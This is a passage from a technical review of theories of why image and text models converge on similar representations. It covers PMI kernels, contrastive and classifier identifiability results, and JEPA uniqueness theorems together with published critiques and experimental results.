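At that smallest constant, the two vectors point in opposite directions and each has length 0.83. At C = 0.92, they are perpendicular and each has length 1.18. The distance between them is 1.67 in both cases. Both solutions are optimal under InfoNCE, so two optimal models can have different angles between their vectors even when the distances are the same.

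The binary loss fixes the constant at log(p/(1 − p)), which reaches 0.22 only with at least five positive pairs for every four negative ones. With equal numbers, the representation can't match the PMI kernel, and the best attainable scores are 0.62 for equal events and −0.62 for different ones. Image and text models would still agree, because there is only one best table of scores if every pair of events sometimes co-occurs and the representation is wide enough. This follows because the binary loss is strictly convex in the table and the tables that vectors can realise form a convex set. Huh and colleagues remark that convergence doesn't need exact representation. This argument supports their remark for the binary loss, although the shared kernel is no longer the PMI.

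They also give a condition under which some constant makes the PMI kernel exactly realisable. Suppose there are N events, and the PMI of every pair of different events lies between log ρ_min and log ρ_min + δ, with neither bound above zero. A suitable constant exists if, for every event z_i,

$$\frac{P(z_i\mid z_i)}{P(z_i)}\;\ge\;e^{N\delta}\rho_{\min}.$$

In the weather example, N = 2, δ = 0 and ρ_min = 0.4. The left side of the condition is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the condition holds. The constant used in the proof is 0.22, the smallest value that works.

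With many events, the condition is hard to meet. It doesn't allow any two different events to co-occur more often than chance. If there are 1,000 equally common events, and each is its own partner in half of its positive pairs, the most frequent pairing of different events can be at most about 0.7% more frequent than the rarest. "Cat" would then be hardly closer to "kitten" than to "truck". Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed. It is sufficient but not necessary for a suitable constant to exist.

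In some worlds no constant works. If the probabilities were swapped, so that rain usually paired with sun, the squared distance between the two vectors would have to be −2.77 whatever the constant, and a squared distance can't be negative. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the binary learner would do best by giving both events the zero vector. The image and text models' representations would then match perfectly but wouldn't distinguish rain from sun. Observing the world more often would help, because neighbouring observations would be more likely to record the same event.

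### Colour in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled the colours of 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, in CIFAR-10 photographs and rounded the colours to a coarse grid. From the counts they computed the PMI of each pair of colours, and reversed its sign and added a constant to get a dissimilarity. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities as closely as possible.

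For language, they used 20 colour words, whose positions in colour space came from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They put each word into three sentences, such as "This color is red", averaged its representations, and ran the same scaling on the distances between words. They did this for two language models, SimCSE, which learned contrastively, and RoBERTa, which learned by predicting hidden words. They compared the results with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal numerical differences look about equally large to people.

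The pixel statistics and both language models gave roughly the same layout as CIELAB, once rotated, shifted, rescaled and reflected for the best match. Earlier work had fitted a general linear map from the language representations to CIELAB. Huh and colleagues avoided this because with 20 colours such a map would overfit and distort distances.

The image side of this experiment is the PMI table itself, not a trained vision network, so the result supports only the premise that pixels and words have similar co-occurrence statistics. That support is valuable because the theorem needs the premise, but colour is a favourable case because it has only three dimensions and changes gradually across most photographs. Huh and colleagues show the match as plotted layouts and describe it as approximate. The theorem also doesn't explain why RoBERTa agrees, since RoBERTa isn't a contrastive learner.

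### Recovering the hidden variables

Another argument for exact agreement starts from how the data arose. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, determine each observation. If every model recovers these variables up to a rotation, then any two models' representations differ by at most a rotation.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of when such recovery is possible. In linear ICA, each observation is a weighted sum of statistically independent hidden variables, as when several microphones record several people talking at once. Linear ICA can recover the original variables, apart from their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Gaussian variables are the exception because independent Gaussian values with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation,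 so the original variables can't be identified from the data.

Linear mixing is a poor model of how a scene becomes an image, and nonlinear mixing destroys the guarantee. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. A journal version followed in 1999. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, restate the result with a construction that goes back to Georges Darmois in the 1950s. From any observations x₁, x₂, …, compute

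$$z_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\quad z_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid x_1),\quad z_3=P(X_3\le x_3\mid x_1,x_2),\;\dots$$

For continuous data, the z's are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. But z₁ depends only on x₁, so a method based only on independence could return a single pixel as one of the image's hidden causes. Starting from a different pixel would give a different answer.

For example, take two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The overall distribution stays the same, so the new coordinates are also independent and Gaussian, but straight lines become spirals. The new variables can generate any data that the old ones can, by first undoing this swirl. Two models could therefore each fit the data perfectly with independent components, yet no linear map would connect their representations.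 More data and more capacity would not help, because both models already match the full distribution.

The same ambiguity affects variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data from Gaussian hidden variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite a large experimental study in which the results of methods in this family varied substantially with their settings and random seeds.

Information beyond the distribution of single observations can remove the ambiguity. The Darmois construction treats observations as independent draws from one distribution, but in a recording, neighbouring moments depend on each other and the statistics change over time. Time-contrastive learning, one of the methods Hyvärinen and colleagues review, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment an observation came from. The hidden variables must be independent within every segment,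 which gives many more constraints than overall independence.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* reports a related problem with the representations of real models. Objectives that matched only the overall distributions of two models' representations failed to match individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough to fix this. The paper assumes that models in different domains recover the same underlying concepts. The theorems on hidden variables are meant to derive this from how the data arose and how the models were trained.

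### How positive pairs identify the hidden variables

In contrastive learning, the extra information is which inputs belong together. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that under the following assumptions it identifies the hidden variables up to a rotation and a rescaling:

- The hidden vector z has N coordinates and unit length, and every direction is equally likely.
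- Given z, the hidden vector z̃ of its positive partner has probability proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere, and a larger κ means closer partners.
- Different hidden vectors always produce different observations.
- The encoder's output lies on a sphere in N dimensions, and the encoder is smooth and flexible enough to reach the optimum of InfoNCE with infinitely many negatives.

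Let h(z) be the representation of the observation that z generates. As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches, apart from constants, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and a distribution proportional to exp(h(z)ᵀh(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when two distributions are the same. At the optimum, with outputs of the right length r = √(τκ), this gives

$$h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z^{\top}\tilde z\quad\text{for all } z,\tilde z.$$

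We still need to show that h is linear. Let e₁, …, e_N be perpendicular unit vectors. The equation above implies that the vectors uᵢ = h(eᵢ)/r are also perpendicular unit vectors, and that the coordinate of h(z) along uᵢ is r zᵢ. Hence h(z) = r(z₁u₁ + … + z_N u_N), so h is linear and consists of a rotation or reflection followed by a rescaling.

Because every hidden vector is equally likely, the PMI of two of them is κ zᵀz̃ plus a constant. The PMI kernel is therefore the kernel of the hidden variables, up to scale and an added constant, and N dimensions are enough to realise it. The theorem also applies separately to any way of turning hidden vectors into observations, so an image encoder and a text encoder would recover the same hidden variables if both kinds of data satisfy the assumptions.

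Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by using invertible networks with random weights to turn ten hidden variables into data. They measured how much of the variation in the hidden variables a linear regression could predict from the learned representation. The regression predicted 99.4% when every assumption was satisfied, compared with 67% from the raw observations. The score from the learned representation stayed between 98% and 99.9% for several other distributions of the hidden variables and their partners. It fell sharply when the hidden variables as a whole were bunched more tightly than positive partners were around each other, since random pairs then look like positive ones.

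Much of this robustness is for a weaker kind of similarity than the theorem guarantees. A regression score of 99% indicates a nearly linear relation, which might include unequal stretching. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that, for hidden variables in a box or other convex region, each individual variable can be recovered, up to order, sign and scale, if the loss uses a suitable non-Euclidean distance. A mismatch between the true and assumed distributions could greatly impair this recovery. In unbounded spaces, the score for matching individual variables was about 99% or higher when the loss fitted the true distribution, and between 44% and 60% when either the true or the assumed distribution of partners was Gaussian.

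### Classifiers that recover hidden variables

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to ordinary classification. Each class c has a unit vector v_c, and the hidden vectors of its members follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c. The network computes a representation f(x) and scores each class by the inner product of f(x) with a weight vector w_c. It is trained to minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting labels.

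Suppose the classes are equally common. At the optimum, the network's log-odds between any two classes c and a must equal the true log-odds:

$$\beta\,\langle w_c-w_a,\,f(x)\rangle=\kappa\,\langle v_c-v_a,\,z\rangle,$$

where β is a learned scale factor. If the differences between class vectors span the whole hidden space, there are enough of these equations to solve for f(x), and the solution is a linear function of z. Two classifiers that both satisfy the assumptions therefore have representations that are equal up to a linear map. The stronger grade isn't available, because the class weights can absorb any invertible map. Reizinger and colleagues do obtain recovery up to rotation and scale in a variant where every training example is its own class and the class weights have unit length. Related theorems compare two such classifiers directly, without assuming hidden variables.

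The differences can span a d-dimensional space only if there are at least d + 1 classes. This excludes one of the networks in the paper's tests, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 coordinates trained to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In simulations with 1,000 samples, a linear map from the learned representation predicted 99.8% of the variation in the hidden variables when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were twenty. With five variables and much tighter classes, the figure dropped to 65.5%. On photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used a linear classifier to decode most of the factors that human annotators had marked, such as an object's shape, with better than chance accuracy. They acknowledge that these factors are probably not the true hidden variables. Decoding the same factor from two networks is also much weaker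 evidence of convergence than showing that their representations are equal up to a linear map, because each may contain a great deal that the other lacks.

### Captions, corpora and width

Captions leave things out, which violates the assumption of one observation per event. Suppose the weather consists of four equally common events: drizzle, downpour, hazy sun and clear sun. Suppose also that the probability of a positive pair is 0.15 for each event with itself, 0.05 for each ordering of two kinds of rain or two kinds of sun, and 0.025 for each ordering of a rain event and a sun event. Photographs show all four events, but captions mention only "rain" or "sun". Merging the events this way gives the text model exactly the two-event world above.

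| Pair of events | PMI for images | PMI for captions |
|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Two kinds of rain, or two kinds of sun | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Rain with sun | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Even when both models reach their optimum, the CKA between their kernels is only 0.85. Further training would not raise it, because the text model gives drizzle and downpour the same vector.

Huh and colleagues concede that models can't converge to the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. For example, language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also write that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, which excludes observations with a random element, such as a scene that different people would caption differently.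 They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two inputs share and each model's capacity together limit how closely the models can agree.

They tested this by asking a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions gave better agreement between language and vision models. This fits the proposed limit, although longer captions differ from short ones in more than the amount of information they contain about the image.

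Even complete descriptions would not be enough if text and images had different co-occurrence statistics. Photographs of sheep often include grass, while articles about sheep may mention wool more often. An ideal image learner could then place "sheep" nearest to "grass", while an ideal text learner could place it nearest to "wool". The choice of positive pairs matters in the same way. Many image models use altered copies of one picture instead of events close together in time, and most of the language models that Huh and colleagues measured learn by predicting the next word. The PMI theorem doesn't cover these image and language models.

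Two models trained on identical data can learn different kernels if they have too few dimensions. The four-event image kernel needs three dimensions: one to separate rain from sun, one to separate drizzle from downpour, and one to separate hazy from clear sun. The last two are equally important. A two-dimensional model fitted to the kernel by least squares can therefore separate the two kinds of rain and merge the two kinds of sun, or do the reverse, with the same error. Theorems about spectral embeddings of positive pairs need an assumption that rules out such ties. Many contrastive learners also use unit-length vectors, which force every event to have the same inner product with itself, although the PMI of an event with itself generally varies between events.

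These theorems describe the layer whose inner products enter the loss. Reizinger and colleagues point out that practitioners often discard the last few layers after contrastive training and use an earlier representation, because it works better on other tasks. The discarded layers can undo changes to that earlier representation, so two models could match exactly in the layer where the loss applies and still differ in the layer that people use.

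## Joint-embedding models trained on matching pairs

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, as a contrastive learner does, but it needs no negative pairs. In the version discussed here, a network turns both inputs of a pair into vectors, and training lowers the squared distance between them. The network could bring that distance to zero by giving every input the same vector, a failure called collapse. The loss therefore includes an anti-collapse term, which constrains the distribution of the vectors as a whole. One such constraint is whitening, which requires each coordinate to have mean zero and variance one, and no two coordinates to be correlated.

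JEPAs and contrastive learners are both self-supervised, meaning they train without human labels. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) used theorems on recovering hidden variables to argue that the Platonic hypothesis can hold for self-supervised models. They noted, however, that the apparent convergence lacked a precise theoretical explanation. Balestriero and LeCun proposed one for JEPAs in October 2026.

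### One problem for every modality

Their theorem covers any number of JEPAs, each trained on its own modality, or kind of data, such as images or text. It assumes finitely many states, one distinct observation of each state per modality, and the same matching pairs in every modality. It also assumes that every model reaches the population optimum of its objective, and that this optimum is unique up to rotation. Let p(z) be the probability of state z, g the injective (one-to-one) map from states to a modality's observations, and π(z, z′) the probability that a matching pair shows states z and z′.

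The loss must also stay the same when all the vectors rotate together, as it does with squared distance and whitening.

For the proof, let f be an image encoder, and let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the vector it assigns to the image of state z. The distance within a pair depends only on h(z) and h(z′), and the anti-collapse term depends only on how the vectors h(z) are distributed, so the loss depends only on h. Since no two states share an image, an image encoder can produce any assignment of vectors to states, and so can a text encoder. Both encoders have the same loss, so the same assignments minimize it. By the uniqueness assumption, these assignments all equal a single assignment h* up to rotation or reflection. The image model learns Q₁h* and the text model learns Q₂h*, where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations or reflections, so the map Q₁Q₂ᵀ turns the text representation into the image representation.

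The argument is short because it relies mostly on the uniqueness assumption. The earlier steps show only that the modalities have the same set of solutions. If those solutions were unique only up to a linear map, the models would agree only up to a linear map. If several unrelated solutions were equally good, the models might not agree at all.

### How whitening and a spectral gap give uniqueness

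Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for squared distance with whitening, under one further condition. Let the representation have k coordinates h₁, …, h_k. Because each has variance one, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2 \;=\; 2k-2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb E\,[h_j(z)\,h_j(z')].$$

Each term in the sum is the correlation between the two members of a positive pair along one coordinate. The best representation therefore consists of the k mutually uncorrelated coordinates for which this correlation is highest.

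To find them, form a pairing matrix with entries

$$M(z,z')=\frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the constant function, which the mean-zero condition excludes. Each remaining eigenvalue, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, is the correlation between partners along its own direction. Ky Fan's maximum principle implies that an optimal representation spans the directions of the k largest remaining eigenvalues. If the spectral gap, μ_k − μ_{k+1}, is positive, this span is unique. Two whitened representations with the same span can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the solution is unique in the required sense.

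In a world with three equally likely states, a one-coordinate representation gives each state a single number. If every positive pair shows the same state twice, the distance within each pair is zero for any representation, so all whitened representations are equally good. Scaling (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) to unit variance gives two of them, (1.22, −1.22, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). These two are orthogonal. The first puts states 1 and 2 further apart than any other two states, while the second gives them the same value.

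Now suppose that pairs also join states 1 and 2, with probability 0.1 in each order. The pairing matrix becomes

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0.7&0.3&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Apart from the eigenvalue for the constant function, its eigenvalues are 1, for (1, 1, −2), and 0.4, for (1, −1, 0). The first solution now has a loss of 1.2, because it separates states that appear together in pairs. The second still has a loss of zero and is the only optimum, up to a change of sign, so an image model and a text model trained on these pairs would both learn it.

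The gap depends on the width of the representation as well as the pairs. In the earlier weather example with four events, the eigenvalues would be 0.6 for telling rain from sun and 0.4 for each of the two finer distinctions. A one-coordinate JEPA then has a unique solution, but a two-coordinate JEPA has the same tie as the two-dimensional contrastive model.

A whitened representation is automatically unique if it has one coordinate fewer than there are states, because it then has to use every direction. The resulting agreement between models is uninformative. For example, with three equally likely states and two coordinates, the representation is an equilateral triangle whichever states are paired, so it doesn't show which states are alike.

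### When modalities pair different states

Real image pairs and text pairs will rarely join the same states with the same frequencies. Balestriero and LeCun bound the resulting disagreement. If M₁ and M₂ are the pairing matrices of two modalities with the same state probabilities, and δ is the spectral gap of M₂, then after the best rotation the root-mean-square distance between the two optimal representations is at most

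$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\sqrt{k}\;\|M_1-M_2\|,$$

where the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. They checked the bound, in a slightly tighter form, on 300 random worlds with 8 to 39 states. The actual distance never exceeded 18% of it.

Because the gap is in the denominator, having nearly the same pairs does not ensure similar representations unless the mismatch is small compared with the gap. In the three-state world, suppose that text pairs join states 1 and 2 with a small probability ε in each order, and that image pairs join states 2 and 3 with the same probability. All other pairs show one state twice. The text model learns (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and the image model learns (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), up to sign. The distance between them is 1, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated solutions. This holds however small ε is, so the two modalities could share 99.9% of their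 pairs and still differ by this much. Reducing ε makes the pairing matrices more alike but shrinks the gap, 6ε, in the same proportion.

The same reasoning can apply to only some directions. Balestriero and LeCun infer that directions well separated from the rest of the spectrum should align across modalities, but those near the cut-off may not align at all.

### Good views, bad views and the cost of nuisance

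A scene can be photographed and described in many ways, so Balestriero and LeCun extend the model to make each observation depend on both the state and a nuisance specific to its modality, such as the camera angle of a photograph or the wording of a caption. These details are nuisances only for alignment. A robot has to keep track of its camera angle, but a text model can't match it because the angle can't be inferred from a caption.

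A good-view JEPA trains on pairs whose nuisances are independent, such as two people's captions of one photograph. A bad-view JEPA trains on pairs that share a nuisance because both members are corrupted copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two copies of a sentence with different words masked.

Encoding nuisance sets a minimum distance between the representations of encoders from different modalities. A whitened encoder's scene-explained fraction is the average, over suitably rotated coordinates, of the square root of the share of variance that the state explains. It equals 1 if the representation depends only on the state and 0 if the state explains none of it. If ρ is the smaller of two encoders' fractions, the mean squared distance between their k-dimensional representations of the same scene is at least 2k(1 − ρ), even after the best rotation. Completely unrelated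 representations have a distance of 2k. If r of an encoder's k coordinates respond only to nuisance, the distance is at least 2r, however good the other encoder is.

Whether a bad-view JEPA encodes nuisance depends on what its corruptions preserve. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, and corrupted copies of a caption have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 along the two main scene directions and 0.7 along a wording direction. If the corruptions act on scene and wording separately, the best representation encodes the first scene direction and the wording, because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. Its squared distance from any whitened image encoder is at least 2, where the maximum is 4. With good views, the correlation along the wording direction is zero, so both coordinates encode the scene, provided that partners are correlated along two scene directions and the correlations have a gap after the second.

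Masking two different captions of a beach scene may leave the same words, which connects the captions even though no one deliberately paired them. With enough data, chains of these overlaps can connect all the descriptions of a scene. But heavy masking also connects captions of different scenes, and more data doesn't fix that.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction, the usual training objective of language models, has the form of a bad-view JEPA because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which shares the same author and style. This analogy motivates their experiments, but their theorems don't cover next-token prediction, whose optimum fixes the representation only up to a linear map.

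### Do two observations of one scene ever join different states?

Balestriero and LeCun describe good views as "two observations of one scene". In November 2026, Li objected in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this description, taken literally, removes the spectral gap. If both observations show the same state, z always equals z′, so the pairing matrix is the identity and every eigenvalue is 1. Every whitened function of the state is then a global minimum. The first version of the three-state world is the smallest example of this.

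Li calculates that with 60 states and 8 coordinates, the set of global minima has 8 × 59 − 36 = 436 dimensions, while the set of rotations of any one solution has only 28. If the number of states is at least 2k + 1, some pairs of optimal representations are as far apart as whitened representations can be, even after the best rotation. The premise that solutions are unique up to rotation holds in this setting only if the representation is wide enough to use every direction, which makes uniqueness automatic.

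Li's objection depends on what "one scene" means. If it means a single state, as when two captions describe the same photograph, the objection applies in full. But the formal theorem allows any symmetric distribution π, including pairs that join different states. For example, two video frames taken a second apart might show two related states, and the pairing matrix could then have a gap. Li accepts that in this case the theorem is a valid and non-vacuous conditional statement, though no experiment has established its premises.

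Balestriero and LeCun's wording supports both readings. They define good views as observations of states that the world relates, which suggests the general version, but their main examples are two photographs or two captions of one scene. One of their simulations has five classes of six states, and its good views link different states within a class. Assuming that these links are uniform, Li calculates that the only gap comes after the fourth eigenvalue, and the simulation uses four coordinates. Convergence is exact in this case, but the shared representation separates only the five classes, not the states within each class.

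Real captions are ambiguous, which might restore a gap. Li proves that when observations don't fully determine the state, a representation learned from same-state pairs can again be unique up to rotation. However, the relevant eigenvalues then depend on what each modality leaves out, so two modalities can each have a unique solution and still disagree. For example, if captions failed to distinguish state 1 from state 2, and photographs failed to distinguish state 2 from state 3, the two models would learn the mismatched solutions from the ε example.

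Li's algebra follows directly from the theorem's conditions and seems right. It shows that exact convergence needs training pairs that join different states, with the same frequencies in every modality, but it doesn't refute the theorem. This requirement is stricter than having two captions per photograph. The lower bound on the effect of nuisance still holds because it doesn't need a gap, but it can only prove that two models disagree. When ρ = 1, the bound is zero, yet two optimal models can still be unrelated.

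Both papers are recent preprints. Li comments on the first version of the theorem paper, dated 29 October 2026. Balestriero and LeCun are not known to have replied publicly.

### When the anti-collapse term asks for a bell curve

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments use their earlier method LeJEPA instead of exact whitening. LeJEPA's anti-collapse term pushes the representations towards a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. This target is stricter than whitening, which allows clouds of many other shapes. Balestriero and LeCun assume uniqueness under this objective without proving it, and Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, proves that the assumption can fail.

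An encoder that ignores nuisance variation gives all observations of a scene the same vector. With finitely many scenes, its outputs form a few isolated points, which fit a bell curve poorly. Giving different vectors to different observations of one scene spreads the points out and improves the fit. If the better fit lowers the loss more than the extra distance within pairs raises it, the best encoder retains the nuisance variation.

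Xu's smallest example has two scenes, each with two equally likely observations, and a one-coordinate representation. Any encoder that ignores nuisance has a loss above 0.417. Placing one scene's observations at 0.1 and 1.3, and the other's at −0.1 and −1.3, gives a loss below 0.369. Every global minimum therefore separates the two observations of at least one scene. Swapping the vectors of those two observations gives another global minimum, because the swap changes neither how the vectors are paired nor their overall distribution. In one dimension the only rotation or reflection is a change of sign, which can't undo the swap, so two optimal models could differ by more than a rotation.

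A second example adds the Gaussian term to exact whitening, with 513 scenes and 512 coordinates. An encoder that represents only the scene has a loss of 2.18, while one that represents only the nuisance has a loss of 1.27. The weight of the Gaussian term, the batch size and the number of views match those in Balestriero and LeCun's standard runs on captions. However, Xu constructed both worlds for the purpose, and in the second the proof guarantees only that nuisance makes up more than 0.015% of an optimal representation's variance. The result refutes uniqueness as a general property of the Gaussian objective but doesn't show how much nuisance real training retains.

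According to a 2026 theorem that Yang reviews in *Close Read*, LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables up to rotation if they are Gaussian and follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion that drifts back towards its mean. Yang finds this direction of the proof correct, but considers the converse, that no other distribution of hidden variables allows such recovery, weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes key facts. The theorem does not conflict with Xu, because when the hidden variables are Gaussian, an encoder can match the bell curve without using nuisance.

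### How many pairs fix the rotation

If two models' representations differ only by a rotation, translating between them requires finding that rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that k matched observations, such as photographs with their captions, are enough if their representations point in k independent directions. Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard calculation, then finds the only rotation that maps each caption's vector to its photograph's vector.

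Li shows that if the matched observations span only r < k directions, the rotation remains undetermined in the other k − r, which leaves (k − r)(k − r − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For k = 8, five independent pairs leave three degrees of freedom, and seven leave only a reflection undetermined. With noise, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to the square root of k divided by the number of pairs, so in practice one needs many more than k pairs.

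Without matching pairs, the averages and correlations of the two sets of vectors can't identify the rotation between them, because a whitened set stays whitened under every rotation. Finer details of the vectors' distribution can identify the rotation if the distribution isn't perfectly symmetrical.

### What the choice of pairs does in trained networks

In their main experiments, Balestriero and LeCun kept the text and the network fixed and changed the pairs. The data were 29,000 photographs from Flickr30k, each with five human-written captions. They trained an image JEPA on crops of the photographs and, separately, text encoders with 33 million parameters from random starting weights. The good-view version took its views from different captions of the same photograph, trimmed and lightly masked, while the bad-view version took them from a single caption. A third version learned by next-token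 prediction, and a control learned the same way from two captions of the same photograph joined together.

They then compared each text encoder with the image JEPA and with DINOv2, a much stronger image model that also learned without text. The test used 1,000 photographs with one caption each. The last column of the table below shows how often the correct caption ranked first after they fitted a single rotation on about 1,000 other pairs.

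| Text encoder | Neighbour overlap with the image JEPA | Neighbour overlap with DINOv2 | Correct caption first, with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.062 | 0.232 | 24.6% |
| Bad views | 0.047 | 0.132 | 13.3% |
| Next-token prediction | 0.042 | 0.122 | 11.8% |
| Next-token prediction on caption pairs | 0.043 | 0.132 | 13.7% |
| Chance | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.1% |

The good-view encoder did best in every column. The control suggests that seeing which captions belonged together wasn't the only reason, since next-token prediction gained little from the same information. Without trimming, the good-view encoder's retrieval rate fell from 24.6% to 18.5%. Balestriero and LeCun think trimming leaves only what two captions share. Trimming also makes captions of different photographs more alike, which might be one way for pairs to link different states.

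Having five captions per photograph also made it possible to estimate the scene-explained fraction. For the 32 strongest directions, it was 0.80 with good views, 0.66 with bad views and 0.61 with next-token prediction. This ranking matches the prediction that more of the representation encodes wording when the views are bad.

An experiment on 7,000 video clips with 20 captions each varied both the image pairs and the text pairs. Good image views were different frames of a clip, and good text views were different captions of it. Overlap between the image and text models was 0.067 with good views on both sides, 0.059 with good text views only, 0.043 with good image views only and 0.039 with neither. DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with the image model trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132), even though crops were the "bad" views. Models agreed more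 when they were trained on the same kind of pairs, as the mismatch bound suggests.

### A small model that aligns better than large ones

Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. Its views were the text that came with an image and two descriptions of that image. On the 1,024 captioned images that Huh and colleagues used, its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184, the mean of three training runs. The best language model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.154 with about 660 times as many parameters. The same network reached 0.111 when trained on the same texts with next-token prediction, and 0.088 when trained with bad views. The good-view model also had a higher CKA score than Qwen2.5-72B, 0.507 to 0.418.

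There are two reservations about the lead over the large language models. A fourth run with a different weight on the Gaussian term reached only 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the weight for the later runs after seeing that result on the benchmark. The mean of all four runs, 0.168, is still ahead. More seriously, an image-captioning model wrote two of each image's three texts, so information from a vision model reached the text encoder. In a smaller experiment, good views with these descriptions scored 0.107. Replacing the descriptions with a text-only paraphrase of the original web text lowered the score to 0.060, barely above the 0.055 that bad views scored on that text. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between objectives on identical texts.

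The headline efficiency figure is a 42-fold reduction in training samples. A good-view model reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and a next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million. The ratio is rough because Balestriero and LeCun scored no earlier checkpoint of the next-token model, which might have reached 0.109 sooner. Each good-view sample also contains three texts instead of one, so the reduction in text is 14-fold. Li adds that the comparison mixes the effect of the objective with that of repeating data, and declines to use it as quantitative support. In a cleaner comparison, with 21.6 million samples for each objective, the 33-million-parameter encoder scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

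A larger pool of images did not make up for bad views in these tests. As the pool grew from 0.4 million to 51 million images, with the number of training samples fixed at 20 million, the bad-view score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057, while the good-view score rose from 0.090 to 0.115.

These results count against the idea that capability alone determines alignment. A language model with 72 billion parameters can do far more than a small text encoder, yet its representation is less like that of DINOv2. Xu uses a four-state task to show how alignment and next-token prediction can conflict. The next token depends on the scene and, more strongly, on a detail that is a nuisance variable for alignment. A JEPA with whitening recovered the scene almost perfectly, but a simple classifier using its slightly noisy representation predicted the token with a loss of 0.674, compared with 0.387 for a network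 trained on next-token prediction. When the detail no longer affected the token, the JEPA did slightly better. Keeping information that a picture lacks can therefore help a model predict exact wording.

### How far the trained models are from exact agreement

The experiments give good evidence that better pairs bring models closer together, but they don't test whether the models converge exactly. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that no experiment meets the theorem's hypotheses exactly. Captions omit most of what a photograph shows, the networks use the Gaussian term instead of whitening, and most image models learned from crops while the good-view text models learned from separate captions.

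The measured agreement is also far from perfect. For the 32 strongest directions of the Flickr good-view encoder, the squared distance from DINOv2 after the best rotation was 33.5, on a scale where identical representations score 0 and unrelated ones 64. Nuisance accounts for at least 12.6 of that distance, and the bound does not explain the rest. After a rotation fitted on about 1,000 pairs, the cosine between a photograph's vector and its caption's vector averaged about 0.3, where exact agreement would give 1. Agreement between the text encoder and the image JEPA was concentrated in a few directions. The correlation was 0.70 along the strongest direction of the text representation and fell to about 0.1 by the sixtieth.

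One experiment bears on whether a rotation is the right kind of map. Balestriero and LeCun trained a language model to write captions from text vectors alone, then gave it image vectors moved into the text space by a single fitted map. They fitted the map on Flickr pairs and tested it on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. On Flickr, an unrestricted linear map had a slightly higher caption-quality score than a rotation (0.531 against 0.504), but on COCO it scored much lower (0.635 against 0.802). We would expect this if one space were roughly a rotation of the other. However, a rotation also has fewer free parameters, so reduced overfitting could explain part of the difference.

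They also tried to recover the rotation without any pairs, using a method that Dominik Schnaus and colleagues published in 2026. On Flickr, the large good-view model ranked the correct caption first for 16.4% of photographs on average, although the figure varied widely between runs. The bad-view and next-token models scored 0.3% or less. On the larger COCO collection, the bad-view model and an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, also aligned well, so good views aren't necessary for this kind of matching. Success shows that the two sets of vectors are similar enough in shape to be matched, but not that their kernels are equal.

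## Models that make the same predictions

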